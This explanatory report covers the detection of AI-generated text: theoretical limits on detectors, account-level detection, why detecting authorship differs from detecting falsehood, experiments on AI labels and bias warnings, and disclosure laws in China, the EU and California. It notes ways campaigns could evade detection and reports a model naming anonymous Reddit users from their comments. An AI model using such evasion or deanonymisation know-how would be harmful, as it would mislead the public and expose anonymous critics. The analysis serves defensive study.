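If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV above about 0.55.

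Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as more advanced models imitated human writing more closely, and they found some support for this in experiments with GPT-2 and small artificial models. So far, the default output of commercial chatbots has not fit this prediction. A detector caught 97 percent of the long machine texts that Desai and colleagues tested and flagged almost no human ones. This is possible only if TV is at least about 0.97, so the machine texts must have differed greatly from human writing. One likely reason is that each company's training gives its chatbot a recognizable style. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models.

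The bound still holds, and it limits detectors most when the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is small. TV can be small for short posts, which leave little room for a distinctive style to appear, and for text imitating a particular person, since the imitation is meant to remove the difference.

### Single posts and whole accounts

A small difference between human and machine text is easier to detect over many posts. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in reply to the theoretical limit on detection. The limit applies to whatever the detector examines at once. If the detector examines a collection of posts from one source, the relevant total variation distance (TV) is between whole collections, and it approaches 1 as the collection grows.

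Suppose some habit of phrasing appears in 55 percent of a model's posts and 45 percent of people's. An investigator can learn almost nothing from one post. But in 100 posts, the habit will appear about 55 times if a model wrote them and about 45 times if a person did, give or take about 5. A machine account would then show the habit more often than a human one about 92 percent of the time. The number of posts needed grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between machine and human writing, so if that difference is half as large, the investigator needs about four times as many posts.

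The results on the real Twitter accounts fit this theory. One of Trokhymovych and colleagues' detectors scored 0.72 on single posts but about 0.97 when it averaged its outputs over 20 posts from each account. However, the operators of those accounts had published messages that revealed their use of AI, so more careful campaigns would be harder to catch. Today's models also write better than those of 2023.

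The theory also assumes that one author wrote every post and that the posts are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that related posts, such as several on one subject, each add less information, so a detector needs more of them. An account that mixes a person's posts with a model's would be even harder to classify. Someone who sends a single comment to a public consultation has no history to examine unless investigators can link the comment to others from the same operation.

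In practice, a website would do better to assess accounts than individual posts. Even then, Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against automatic bans and want a person to review any penalty, because the detector will sometimes mistake real people for bots. When few accounts are automated, many of those flagged may be human.

Better detection puts real people who post anonymously at risk, because the same abilities that expose an invented voter could help a government or an employer find a critic. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 recent Reddit comments, and it named the username behind 31 percent of them with no list of candidates and no web access. It did much better on frequent posters.

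### Authorship and truth

Removing machine-written posts would be a crude way to remove false ones. Suppose models wrote 300 of 1,000 posts about the minimum wage, and a tenth of the posts are false, whether a model or a person wrote them. A filter that removed every machine-written post would delete 30 of the 100 false posts, along with 270 true ones.

A detector might still be useful against falsehood if models wrote differently when their claims were false. People sometimes write differently when they lie, and researchers have had some success in detecting lies by style. Schuster and colleagues tested whether this works for models. They had Grover add short answers to questions about CNN news articles, and people labeled each answer true or false. A classifier trained on these labels was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for always choosing the more common label. Part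 of its success came from length, since longer answers were more likely to contain an error. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy fell to 62 percent.

The same kind of style-based classifier was more accurate at telling Grover's answers from human ones (83 percent) than at detecting falsehoods.

In a second test, the researchers reversed statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or removing words such as "not". When they changed two statements in an article, the classifier's accuracy was 53 percent, about the same as guessing. In the test with added answers, a volunteer who could consult other sources had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for one who could not. This compares only two people, but it suggests that verifying facts works better than studying style for finding false claims.

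Detectors and models have both improved since 2019, but there is still no reason for a false sentence to look different from a true one. A model can describe the invented Ohio survey in the same style as a real one. Machine-text detection is better suited to catching deception about who is speaking, such as when one operator runs hundreds of accounts that pose as ordinary voters.

### Labels and bias warnings

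Website operators who know that a model wrote a text can tell their readers. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author.

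The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so it is unlikely to have removed more than a fifth of the effect. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Almost 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain these results.

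The word "expert" may have offset some people's distrust of AI. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so the experiment does not show whether a label would make people more careful about false claims. Other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

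Warnings about political bias have a clearer effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a conversation with ChatGPT reduced people's agreement with an economic misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read a warning that ChatGPT was slanted against their party, the reduction was 0.86 points, 28 percent less. This warning, the strongest version, included facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. A general notice that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect.

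People seem to care less about whether they are talking to a machine than about whose side it is on. People who read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more in the conversation. A politician could use a similar warning to turn supporters against a chatbot that corrects the politician's false claims.

### Labeling laws

China, the European Union and California all have laws on disclosing AI use, but not all of them cover written text. The table gives the laws' starting dates.

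| Law | Applies from | Main duty | Covers text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labeling measures | September 1, 2025 | Services add visible and hidden labels to AI-generated content, and users declare it when they post it | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | Developers mark AI output so that software can detect it, and professional users disclose some of it to readers | Yes |
| California AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | Large AI services put hidden marks in their output and offer a visible label and a free detection tool | No, only images, video and audio |
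| California's bot law | July 1, 2019 | People who use a bot to influence a vote or a sale may not mislead anyone about its being a bot | Yes |

All four starting dates have passed, though the EU moved to give AI systems already on the market a few more months to add the machine-readable marks. The extra time does not apply to the duty to inform readers.

China's rules go furthest because they also require online platforms to look for hidden labels and warn readers about content that appears to be AI-generated. But the hidden label is in a file's metadata, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a new post.

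The EU requires anyone who publishes AI-written text to disclose that AI wrote it if the text is meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, which would include many claims about the minimum wage. This rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. A lobby group that reviews its AI-written claims and takes responsibility for them can therefore publish them without a label.

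California's bot law comes closest to addressing invented voters, since it prohibits passing off an automated account as a person. But it applies only to automated accounts, so a campaign worker who has a chatbot write 200 claims and posts them by hand probably would not break it.
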